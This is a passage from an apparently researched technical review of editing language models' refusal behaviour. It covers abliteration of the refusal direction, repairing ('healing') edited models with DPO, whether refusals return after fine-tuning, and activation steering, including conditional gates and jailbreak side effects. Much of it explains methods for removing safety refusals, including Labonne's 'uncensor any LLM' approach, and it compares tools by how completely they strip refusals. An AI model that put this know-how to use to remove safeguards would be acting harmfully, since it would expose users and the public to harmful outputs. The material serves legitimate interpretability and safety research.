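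The results of Wollschläger and colleagues also weaken the geometric argument for careful edits. They found some perpendicular directions that still affected each other, which can happen because later layers combine directions nonlinearly. A cosine of zero between the refusal and arithmetic directions is therefore encouraging, but an editor still has to test the model's arithmetic.

If refusal has several dimensions, removing each extra direction takes away more of what the model can represent, and the benefit is uncertain. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. The directions differed, though those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much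 the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place, so a single direction may be enough to increase or decrease refusal but not quite enough to eliminate it.

### Careful and crude versions compared

Young's 2025 comparison put several abliteration tools through the same tests. One of them searches automatically, trying many settings and looking for low KL divergence together with few refusals. Two others compute a direction and apply the edit in a single pass. Young ran all three on three models for which the original's scores were available. The changes in GSM8K were:

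| Model | Original score | Search for low KL | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | −4.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | −18.8 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Average | | −7.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The tool designed to keep the disturbance smallest harmed arithmetic the most. The tools differed much less on MMLU, where average losses were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 points.

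Yi-1.5-9B accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the search tool's average loss is 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the two single-pass tools together. The drop on Yi is much too large to be sampling error, although strict matching could account for part of it. Anyone who got such an edit would want to discard it or try to repair the model with further training.

Young also made each edit only once and didn't match the tools on how much refusal they removed, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking. The search tool left the models refusing between 16% and 25% of harmful requests. If the single-pass tools left more refusals than that, they may have preserved more arithmetic ability because they changed the models less. Single-pass tools also aren't necessarily crude, since one of them offers both projection and norm preservation.

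KL divergence was a poor guide to the damage here too. After the search tool's edit, DeepSeek-7B had a KL divergence of 0.04, the lowest of the eight models for which Young measured it, but lost 4.5 points on GSM8K. Mistral-7B had a KL divergence of 0.32 and lost almost no points.

A small self-published experiment from 2026 compared crude and screened edits more directly, on Qwen3.5-27B. Someone else had made the crude edit, taking the direction from one layer chosen by rule of thumb and not checking the result. The experimenter made the screened edit using Arditi and colleagues' procedure, and expected it to avoid about three-quarters of the crude edit's TruthfulQA loss.

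The screened edit lowered the test score almost as much as the crude edit did. When the test was scored by the total probability given to the true options, the original model scored 58.4%, the crude edit lost 7.0 points and the screened edit lost 6.2. On the version with a single right option, the original answered 329 of 817 questions correctly, the crude edit 282 and the screened edit 288. The six-question difference between the two edits is well within chance. The screened edit had a KL of only 0.03 on harmless prompts, well within the usual limit.

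Of 39 prompts meant to provoke refusal, the model refused 35 before editing, 7 after the crude edit and none after the screened edit. Screening therefore removed refusals more completely, with about the same loss of capability. A screened edit weakened until it also left 7 refusals might have lost less, so the experiment may understate the benefit of screening. It also covered only one model, one run and one capability benchmark. Still, it offers little evidence that a KL screen will protect truthfulness, and the court's edit, which also came from a search for low KL, lost even more.

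Young's 2026 study is much larger, covering ten original models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and 42 edited versions of them. Young made the edited versions by several methods, always with a KL divergence of at most 0.1. The study used five benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic, coding and instruction following, which did not include TruthfulQA. Changes in the average score ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Differences of one or two points are within the noise, so most of these edits had no clear effect on the average.

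Stronger removal didn't necessarily reduce capability more. Young also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published. Four of them refused less than the best of Young's own edits to the same model, and their average capability stayed within a point of the original's.

Young also repeated the ten edits to the two smallest models, changing little except the random numbers that guide the search. The share of harmful requests that the edited model still refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. Differences of that size between two tools run once each, as in the 2025 comparison, could easily be due to luck.

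The KL limit was again a poor guide to capability. Across 56 edited models, the correlation between KL and the change in capability was −0.03. Young had measured KL only on the first token of the answer. A better measure was how much less probable the original model's complete answers to harmless prompts became under the edited model, token by token. Its correlation with the change in capability was −0.48, so models that had drifted further over whole answers tended to lose more capability. Whole answers are probably the better basis for a quick screen.

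The worst capability losses came from trying to make the edit more exact. In the Gemma and OLMo models, which rescale each block's output, part of the refusal direction survives the standard edit. Young corrected for the rescaling, and all four models then refused less. On Gemma-4-31B, the refusal rate fell by a further 20 points, but average capability dropped 21.4 points below the original model's, and the HumanEval coding score dropped by 53 points. On OLMo-2-32B, the correction reduced refusals by only 3 points and left average capability 8.1 points below the original model's. Both edits had stayed within the KL limit during the search, and the Gemma edit had a KL value of 0.06.

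## Repairing an edited model with preference training

If an edit damages a model, the editor can discard the edit or train the model further and hope to recover the lost scores. Editors call this further training healing. It usually uses ordinary prompts with good answers and doesn't target the skill that suffered.

### Healing pruned models

The term "healing" comes from research on pruning, which here means deleting whole layers to make a model smaller. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) describes deleting blocks of layers from seven models and then "healing" them with a small amount of training on web text. Deleting layers creates a mismatch, because the next surviving layer receives a different residual stream from the one it was trained on. A little training lets the remaining layers adapt. Abliteration creates a milder mismatch,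 since every layer receives a stream with one component missing, so it is reasonable to expect healing to help there too.

The healed models predicted the next token nearly as well as the originals, and deleting more layers worsened their predictions only gradually. Healing helped only modestly on MMLU. With or without it, scores held up until about half the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, or a fifth in the Qwen models, and then fell to the level of guessing. A healed model could therefore do no better than guessing on MMLU while still predicting the next token nearly as well as the original.

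### The DPO loss

The best-known attempt to heal an abliterated model used direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one such pair as

$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

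Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio gap, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

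Suppose the reference gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so it favours the wrong answer by a factor of about 7. After some training, the model gives both −39. The first log-ratio is then +1 and the second −1, for a gap of 2. With $\beta=0.1$ the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(0.1\times2)=-\ln(0.55)\approx0.60$$

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 20 would lower the loss to 0.13. Pairs that the model has already learned also push it less. At a gap of 20, the push is about a quarter as strong as at the start.

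The loss depends only on the gap. If both answers had ended at −41, the gap would still be 2, but the preferred answer would be less likely than before training. The DPO loss can therefore fall without good answers becoming more likely.

### A damaged reference

Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss from a goal with two parts. The model should earn a high reward, and it should stay close to the reference, as measured by KL divergence, with $\beta$ setting how much closeness counts. The model that best meets this goal is

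$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward that the preferences imply. If two answers earn the same reward, their relative probability stays exactly as it was in the reference.

The reference model is normally the model as it stood when DPO began. In healing, that is the damaged, edited model, so nothing in the loss refers to the original. In the earlier example, an edit swapped the probabilities of a true answer at 0.55 and a false one at 0.45. If the preference pairs imply no difference in reward between the two, the ideal result of DPO keeps the swap. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO would restore the original odds if the pairs gave the true answer a reward advantage of just 0.04. Real training is less exact than the formula, and pairs about one subject also shift answers on others. Healing with general-purpose pairs depends on this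 effect.

Weakening the constraint that keeps the model close to its reference, the damaged copy, doesn't solve this. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that a weaker constraint generally improved scores on a chat benchmark, up to a point. In repair, a weaker constraint lets the model move further from the damaged copy but doesn't pull it towards the original model. Using the original as the reference would do so, but it would also pull the model back towards the original's refusals.

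The alternative to preference training is to train the edited model to match the original's answers on harmless prompts, for example by minimising the KL divergence between the two models. This penalises any difference from the original on those prompts, including differences that no preference pair covers. If the edit was meant to reduce false refusals, the editor must leave out harmless prompts that the original refused, or the training will teach the model to refuse them again.

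In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used supervised training to repair pruned models with answers written by the unpruned originals. A Llama model with a quarter of its layers removed recovered to 91% of its original score on multiple-choice tasks. Training on the same prompts with answers from another source left it 26 points lower. This is good evidence that the original model's answers are better for repair than generic ones, but the study compared two kinds of supervised training and didn't test DPO.

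### Labonne's example

Labonne (2024), in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, abliterated a model made by merging versions of Llama 3 8B, and its scores fell on every benchmark. Labonne expected more supervised training to damage the model further and chose DPO as a lighter treatment. Labonne's page for the healed model gives these scores:

| Test suite | Original | Edited | Healed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
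| AGIEval (human exams) | 44.13 | 43.29 | 43.73 |
| GPT4All (mostly common sense) | 73.52 | 73.33 | 73.60 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.05 | 57.47 | 59.36 |
| Bigbench (mixed reasoning) | 46.77 | 46.17 | 46.80 |
| Average | 55.87 | 55.06 | 55.87 |

The average score returned exactly to its original value, but the AGIEval score recovered only about half of its loss, and the GSM8K score, which Labonne measured separately, didn't improve. Labonne suggested that the training pairs contained too little mathematics, which fits the theory that DPO restores the abilities its pairs reward.

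This became a popular argument for healing, but the evidence is limited. The edit had lowered scores by 0.8 points on average, and most of the changes in the table are too small to distinguish from noise with one run of each model. Labonne also describes the healed model as fully uncensored without giving a refusal rate.

A more recent case involved much more damage, although supervised training caused it, not a refusal edit. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes an 8B model whose average score fell by 20.5 points to 49.0, then rose to 59.2 after DPO, recovering about half the loss. A 30B model gained 15.9 points on MMLU, while its other four categories changed by between −2.3 and +0.5.

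Before DPO, the model often ran out of space before it finished reasoning. DPO cut the share of MMLU answers that hit the length limit from 34% to 8%, so much of the gain probably came from finishing answers rather than from knowing more. DPO, whose preference data rewarded length, also damaged instruction following. The benchmark's prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and compliance fell from 99% before the supervised training to 70% after it and 10% after DPO.

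### The missing control

Labonne does not report scores for the unedited model after the same DPO training, so we cannot tell whether the training repaired the damage or raised the scores as it might have for any model.

Testing this takes four scores. Let $O$ and $E$ be the original and edited models' scores, and $O^+$ and $E^+$ their scores after identical training. The share of the damage that the training repaired is

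$$1-\frac{O^+-E^+}{O-E}$$

In Labonne's example, $O-E$ is 0.81 and the healed model scores 55.87. The repair was complete if the same training would have left the original model at 55.87 too. If it would have raised the original to 56.68, the healed model is still 0.81 points behind, so the training repaired nothing.

Training can raise benchmark scores even when there is no damage to repair. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), ordinary supervised training on one task raised an undamaged Llama 3.2 3B's average score on nine other benchmarks from 56.0% to 61.1%. TruthfulQA rose by 5.5 points, more than three times the drop caused by Labonne's edit, while GSM8K fell by 1.6 points. Someone who saw the same changes in an abliterated model would probably conclude that healing had restored truthfulness but not arithmetic. Labonne used a different kind of training on a different model, so the size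 of the effect may not carry over.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, ran the control on a pruned Qwen3-8B, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better):

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 23.5 | 17.3 |
| One layer removed | 24.2 | 17.6 |
| Three layers removed | 26.8 | 19.0 |

Training improved the original model almost as much as it improved the two pruned models. Both pruned models ended well ahead of the untrained original, so comparing them only with that model would wrongly suggest that training had more than repaired them. Garcia calculates that training repaired 60% of the damage from removing one layer and 48% of the damage from removing three. These figures may overstate the repair, because training lowered all the perplexities. Measured as a percentage above the original's perplexity at the same stage,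 the damage fell from 3.0% to 1.7% with one layer removed and from 14.0% to 9.8% with three, a repair of about 40% and 30%.

A study of speech recognition, *On the Role of Encoder Depth* (2026), gave pruned and full models the same training and found that the pruned model improved more in seven of nine conditions. In one Dutch test, training reduced the word error rate by 4.2 points in the pruned model and 2.6 in the full one. Training therefore repaired some of the damage from pruning, but well over half of the improvement in that test also occurred in the full model.

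For a refusal edit, giving the original model the same training as a control requires one more training run and one more set of tests. Training the edited model to match the original's answers largely avoids the need for this control, because the original would have almost nothing to learn from that training. A gain in the edited model is then much more likely to come from repairing damage done by the edit.

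### Whether refusals come back

Training meant to repair an edited model can also undo the edit. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) abliterated five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then gave them routine further training. Abliteration reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised training raised it back to 61%, although only about one in a thousand training examples was a refusal.

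As a control, the study gave unedited models the same supervised training. They then refused 94% of the requests, close to their original rate, so training alone did not generally create the refusals. SOLAR-10.7B was an exception. Its refusal rate rose from 60% to 79% without any edit, which may explain why its edited version returned all the way to 62%.

After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the edited models still had a refusal rate of only 7%. DPO is a simpler method with the same goal, so it may also leave a refusal edit in place. The evidence for this is weak, because Glass and colleagues used different data for the two kinds of training and warn against attributing the difference in results to the method. Training with DPO on pairs that prefer refusals would presumably bring them back.

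The behavior that the training data reward probably matters more. Glass and colleagues also edited the models to give shorter answers, which the supervised data rarely contradicted. On average, 73% of that effect survived, compared with 31% for the refusal edit. An edit to a model's political answers would probably weaken in the same way if the healing data contain the old answers.

The only reliable way to tell whether an edit has worn off is to measure refusals again after preference training, because inspecting the weights won't reveal it. In every run, the training reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights, even where refusals had largely returned, apparently through a different mechanism.

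Results for a healed model should therefore include both the share of damage repaired and the share of the edit that survived. *Spectral Unforgetting* scores repair methods similarly, using the harmonic mean of the share healed and the share preserved, which is high only when both are high. If healing repaired 90% of the damage but kept only 31% of the edit, the combined score would be 46%.

### Repair or cover

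The studies of pruned models suggest that healing restores some abilities much more easily than others. The Llama model that got back to about 90% of its score on choosing among answers reached only 63% on tasks where it had to write a solution. Shrestha and colleagues then made the repair as easy as they could, training pruned models on the originals' own solutions to GSM8K's practice problems:

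| Model | Original GSM8K score | After pruning | Best after healing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Much of the remaining problem was basic arithmetic. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly, then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Healing only partly restored accuracy on one-digit sums, which required a single digit of output, so the remaining errors couldn't be due to the length of the answer. One public model with half its layers removed still had trouble with such sums after training on nearly 100 billion tokens.

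Damage from abliteration should be far easier to repair, but Labonne's result has the same pattern on a small scale. The model recovered on most multiple-choice tests but not on GSM8K, which an editor who checked only the multiple-choice average would have missed.

A model can regain its full score on a benchmark and still answer differently from the original. If an edit breaks 40 correct answers and healing fixes 40 others that the original got wrong, the score returns to normal but the 40 broken answers are still wrong. The item-by-item comparison used for McNemar's test would show 40 changes in each direction, whereas a true repair would show few in either. The comparison works best on tasks that don't resemble the healing data, because a model that has only learned to do well on familiar questions will still differ from the original on those tasks.

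## Steering activations while the model runs

Abliteration and healing both change the weights, and an editor who regrets the result has to go back to an earlier copy. Activation steering leaves the weights alone. The software that runs the model adds a vector to the residual stream, and the operator can change its strength from one request to the next or switch it off. The rule is the addition step given earlier for directions, written here as

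$$h' = h + s\,r$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $r$ is the steering vector and $s$ is its strength. If $r$ is the refusal direction, a positive $s$ makes the model refuse more and a negative $s$ makes it refuse less. The same rule works for other behaviours, such as flattery or a political leaning, each with its own vector.

### Layer, token and strength

Editors usually steer in the middle layers. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried every layer and kept the one where adding and subtracting the vector had the most balanced effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, that was layer 13 of 32. But when Siu and colleagues searched for the best layer with five steering methods, it often differed between methods, even for the same model and behaviour.

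Adding a vector at one layer is enough, because the residual stream carries it to every later layer. Removing a direction usually requires editing the activations at every layer, since later layers can write it back.

The editor also chooses the tokens at which to steer the model's activations. Some methods steer at every token, including those in the user's question. Others steer only after the question, so the model processes the question normally. Steering only after the question probably causes fewer side effects, but it may also weaken the intended effect.

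Strength has no common unit, so two papers that both report a strength of 2 may describe very different edits. In the running example, refused prompts average (4,2) and answered prompts average (1,2). If $r$ is the raw difference, (3,0), a strength of 1 moves the average answered prompt exactly onto the average refused one. If the editor first scales $r$ to length 1, the same move takes a strength of 3. Activation sizes also vary between models. Li and Kasneci halved the strength they used in training for Qwen2.5-14B because its activations were larger at the chosen layer.

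### Fixed and conditional steering

Adding a fixed vector shifts the activations by the same amount for every prompt. Suppose an activation is a pair of numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds 3. To make it refuse a harmful prompt at (2,2), an editor adds (1.5,0), which moves the prompt to (3.5,2). But a harmless prompt at (1.8,2) moves to (3.3,2), so the model now refuses that too. The addition has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 1.5, so it can't make the model better at telling the two prompts apart.

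Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, show what this looks like in practice. With a refusal vector added, a small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro. Their remedy is to steer only when the prompt resembles a target set. In slightly simplified form, the rule becomes

$$h' = h + f(h)\,s\,r, \qquad f(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h,c)>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

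The condition vector $c$ represents the target set, and $\theta$ is a threshold. Take $c=(1,0)$ and $\theta=0.7$. A harmful prompt at (3,2) has a cosine of 0.83 with $c$, so the gate opens and the software adds the vector. The average harmless prompt, (1,2), has a cosine of 0.45 and passes through unchanged. With the gate, the Qwen model answered the question about the euro, although it listed the European Union as a country.

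Lee and colleagues computed a condition vector for harmfulness from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, then searched automatically for the best layer and threshold. Developers can combine conditions, for example to make the model refuse anything about hate speech or adult content. They can also reverse a condition, so that a legal assistant refuses anything that is not about legal advice.

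When the gate stays shut, the answer is identical to the original model's, which no fixed vector can guarantee. So the average damage is roughly the damage to a steered answer times the share of prompts that open the gate. If steering every answer lowers the GSM8K score by 6 points and the gate opens on 5% of the problems, the score falls by about 0.3 points. But once the gate opens, the vector stays on for the rest of the answer, so a single false alarm can spoil the whole answer.

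Other methods also spare ordinary prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) uses a null-space constraint instead of a gate. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that tracks how far a model is acting as its default assistant rather than another character. Steering towards the assistant end reinforces helpful and harmless behaviour. Capping activations along this axis, instead of shifting them all, roughly halved the share of harmful answers from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B without lowering their scores for mathematics or instruction following.

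### Reducing false refusals

A gate helps least with false refusals, because it would have to turn steering on for "how do I kill the lights?" and leave it off for a real threat, a distinction the model already gets wrong. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to find a direction specific to false refusals and remove it on every prompt.

They computed two differences in means. One compares harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones and gives a true refusal direction, $v$. The other compares harmless prompts that look harmful with ordinary harmless ones and gives a false refusal direction, $w$. Removing $w$ from Llama-2 7B raised the share of harmless look-alikes it answered from 14.8% to 100%. It also raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 2.3% to 46.1%, so the two directions overlapped.

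Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap first, using the same kind of projection as in abliteration but with an adjustable strength, $\lambda$. With $v$ scaled to length 1,

$$w' = w - \lambda\,(v\cdot w)\,v$$

At $\lambda=1$, removing the new direction $w'$ leaves the true refusal component unchanged. Suppose $v=(1,0)$, $w=(0.8,0.6)$, and a harmful prompt's activation is $(4,2)$, so its refusal component is 4. Removing $w$ cuts that component to about 0.5, and the model would probably stop refusing. With $\lambda=1$, $w'$ points along $(0,1)$, so removing it leaves the component at 4. With $\lambda=0.8$, removing $w'$ lowers the component to 3.2.

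These are the results for five models with $\lambda=1$, with MMLU and ARC changes in percentage points:

| Model | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 3.2% → 2.3% | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 3.1% → 6.1% | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 1.6% → 5.4% | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 1.6% → 2.3% | −0.3 | −0.4 |
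| Llama-2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% | −0.4 | −0.2 |

This is a good trade. The largest rise in harmful answers, in Llama-2 7B, amounts to about five requests out of 128. All ten capability scores fell, so the method probably does reduce capability, but only by 0.4 points on average. By comparison, adding Llama-2's default safety prompt lowered ARC scores by 0.9 to 8.4 points. However, the method left many false refusals in place, and Wang and colleagues didn't test arithmetic, coding or instruction following. They also tested harmful requests only in plain form, which would miss the weakness to jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé found.

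Lowering $\lambda$ makes the edit stronger. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama-2 7B refused at $\lambda=1$, agreed at 0.8 but warned that this could harm the fish's health, and gave plain instructions at 0.6. Compliance with harmful requests also rose as $\lambda$ fell, slowly in Llama-2 13B and faster in the other models tested, so the right value has to be found for each model. MMLU scores hardly changed at any setting, which Wang and colleagues attribute to screening by KL divergence on the first token.

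They also tried adding the true refusal direction to Llama-2 7B to make up for any lost safety. The model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and its MMLU and ARC scores fell. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to as much as 64.6, because the model declined more questions and the scoring favoured caution. A change in TruthfulQA score can therefore reflect a change in refusals as much as in truthfulness, at least on the version where the model writes its own answers.

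An earlier method used a classifier to decide when to steer. Llama-2 7B answered 91.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a false refusal benchmark, with this method and 85.2% with Wang and colleagues' method. But it also answered 6.5% of the unsafe prompts with the earlier method and none with Wang and colleagues', and its MMLU scores were 40.5% and 47.2% respectively. Wang and colleagues took the earlier method's figures from its original paper, so some of the MMLU difference may come from the test set-up.

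### Side effects across 18 datasets

Siu and colleagues made the broadest study of what steering disturbs. They used 18 datasets and three main models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and steered them to stop refusing, to invent less or to show less social bias. They compared five methods:

| Method | How it finds the vector | How it applies the vector |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Removes it at every layer |
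| ACE | Difference in means | Resets activations along it to a baseline value |
| CAA | Difference in means on two-option questions | Adds it after the user's question |
| PCA | Direction in which activations vary most | Adds it at one layer |
| LAT | Direction in which differences between random pairs vary most | Adds it at several layers |

ACE sets the component along the refusal direction to its average over harmless prompts, rather than to zero as plain removal does. In the running example, this moves a refused prompt from (4,2) to (1,2) and leaves the average harmless prompt at (1,2).

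The study measures entanglement as

$$E=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{change}_i)^2}$$

over the $n$ datasets that the editor did not mean to affect. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. If three scores stay put and a fourth moves by 12 points, $E$ is 6, while the average change is only 3.

Averaged over methods and models, entanglement in percentage points was:

| Behaviour tested | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
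|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Commonsense morality | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | |
| Refusal | | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Steering changed reasoning by less than 2% in every case, so an editor who checked only reasoning would have missed its larger effects elsewhere. Social behaviour, which covers flattery, brand bias, posing as human and trying to keep the user talking, worsened by as much as 76%, while commonsense morality worsened by at most 26%. Of 990 side effects, 515 were harmful and 343 beneficial. The harmful ones were also larger, accounting for 84% of the sum of squared effects.

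The social results are less certain than the rest because they come from about 110 prompts per behaviour, scored by a model judge that agrees only moderately well with people. The reasoning result is also narrower than it sounds, because the main tests were multiple-choice and the models had to answer without working through the problem first.

Side effects varied widely between models. Removing refusal badly worsened Llama's moral judgement and its recognition of hateful statements but left Qwen's almost unchanged. Kabir and Tiganj found the opposite pattern for hateful statements in the same two models. Both studies removed a difference-in-means direction, so the discrepancy must come from details such as the prompts used to compute it or the way the test was scored. A side effect measured in one study is therefore a weak guide to what someone else will get, even when editing the same model.

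The strangest side effect came from steering against hallucination, which moved Gemma's political answers left by up to 28% and Llama's right by up to 25%. Siu and colleagues measured these shifts by comparing the probabilities of two answer options. In practice, Llama gave neither option about two-thirds of the time across the steering experiments, so the change would be less clear to users than it is in these figures.

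The standard runs used the KL screen described earlier. Removing it made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. Some of the screen's benefit therefore comes from choosing weaker edits. PCA and LAT removed almost no refusals on Llama with the screen, but more than half without it.

Conditional steering did better. For refusal removal, it matched the effect of the unscreened edits, with entanglement close to that of the screened ones. Because the effects were similar, this is evidence that the edit was careful. Conditional steering was also usually the most effective setting against hallucination, with only slightly more entanglement. It did worse on bias because the bias prompts looked too much like the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so the gate opened when it shouldn't have. The gate also didn't always prevent serious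 damage. Steering Llama against one type of hallucination still made it more biased, less moral and more likely to answer harmful requests.

The study didn't test *adding* refusals, so it doesn't show how doing so affects capability. The unsteered models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, so there was little room to improve.

### Steering during training

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to get some benefits of steering without steering the finished model. The researchers computed vectors for traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the models on data that brings out these traits, such as wrong answers to mathematics questions. Subtracting a trait's vector after training reduced the trait but also lowered MMLU scores.

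The alternative is to add the vector for the *unwanted* trait during training and remove it afterwards. Training changes the weights to fit the data, so if the vector already produces the malice found in the data, the weights change less in that direction, and the model behaves normally once the vector is removed. Anthropic reports that this method causes little or no loss on MMLU.

*Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, by members of the same project, compares the two approaches at equal effect. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also became more willing to invent things. They then tuned each kind of steering until hallucination was back to its original level:

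| | Accuracy on new facts | MMLU |
|---|---:|---|
| No steering | 93% | |
| Steering at run time | 37% | Substantial loss |
| Steering during training | 79% | Preserved |

Run-time steering reduced knowledge of new facts by 56 points, while steering during training reduced it by 14. This is strong evidence for steering during training, although it covers one model and one trait. MMLU can miss losses of this size, since the score held up while the model steered during training failed to learn or keep about one in seven of the new facts.

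The method is mainly a way to stop further training from harming a model, but it may also work for editing a finished one. The researchers added a trait vector while training Qwen on its own answers to medical questions, which by itself should change the model very little. Flattery and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. They didn't test whether the model lost any specific knowledge.

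### Separating the safety cost

Steering a model towards one behaviour can weaken its refusals, even when the two are unrelated. Li and Kasneci found that a vector for shorter answers raised the average success rate of jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B by 8 points. They asked whether the part of a vector that weakens refusals can be removed while keeping the part that produces the intended behaviour.

Their method learns a direction $b$ of length 1, removes it from the steering vector $v$ and rescales the result to the original length:

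$$v^* = v-(v\cdot b)\,b$$

The goal in choosing $b$ is to make the steered model at least as likely as the original to refuse harmful prompts. Two constraints limit how far the intended behaviour may change and how much more often the model may refuse harmless prompts. Each constraint has a weight in the training loss that rises while the model breaks the constraint and falls once the model satisfies it, so the editor sets the limits but doesn't have to tune the weights by hand.

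Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for willingness to be corrected, power-seeking and confidence in the model's own abilities. Average jailbreak success rates over seven kinds of attack were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
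| Learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction from the vector helped much less, which fits Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that several directions control refusal. The corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on average in the larger Qwen and slightly over 100% in the other two models. They also worked against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used in training. False refusals on XSTest were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's rate. In one test on Llama, dropping both constraints raised false refusals by 50 points and eliminated the intended effect.

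"Separable" may be slightly too strong. In both Qwen models, jailbreak success fell below its original level, whereas removing only a harmful component should have returned it to that level. The training goal also rewards extra refusal, so the corrected vector may partly compensate for the damage instead of just avoiding it. This hardly matters to an editor who wants a safe model. The learned direction doesn't transfer well, though. An average of the directions for the three behaviours removed only about half of the damage from a flattery vector, so each new vector needs its own search.

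The correction did not reduce the loss of capability. Ordinary steering lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 3.3 to 6.8 points, depending on the behaviour and whether the editor added or subtracted the vector. The corrected vectors lowered it by 3.9 to 7.2 points. Both Qwen models lost less on average, but the larger one lost up to 9.5 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. A constraint protects only the abilities it covers, and Li and Kasneci had set no limit on losses in arithmetic or knowledge.

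### Reversible but fragile

Steering takes little data and computing time to set up. Wang and colleagues needed 128 prompts of each type, and Lee and colleagues could repeat most of their experiments within an hour. Li and Kasneci's correction took about 90 minutes on one processor for the smaller models. An operator can try several strengths in one afternoon, give different customers different settings and undo a mistake immediately.

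A steering edit exists only in the software around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave the vector out. Steering therefore can't add lasting refusals to an open model. Further training changes the activations, so the operator then has to retest the vector and perhaps compute a new one. Gates can also fail. In the conditional runs of Siu and colleagues, the listed thresholds were all cosines below 0.16, so a modest change in the activations, perhaps from a new system prompt, could open or close the gate by mistake.

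Some steering can be made permanent. Wang and colleagues folded their removal step into the weights with the same algebra as abliteration, and a fixed addition can become a constant that the layer always adds. The model then runs at its normal speed on ordinary software, as it does after weight arithmetic, which adds a difference between two models' weights. A gate can't be folded in this way because it has to be computed for each prompt.

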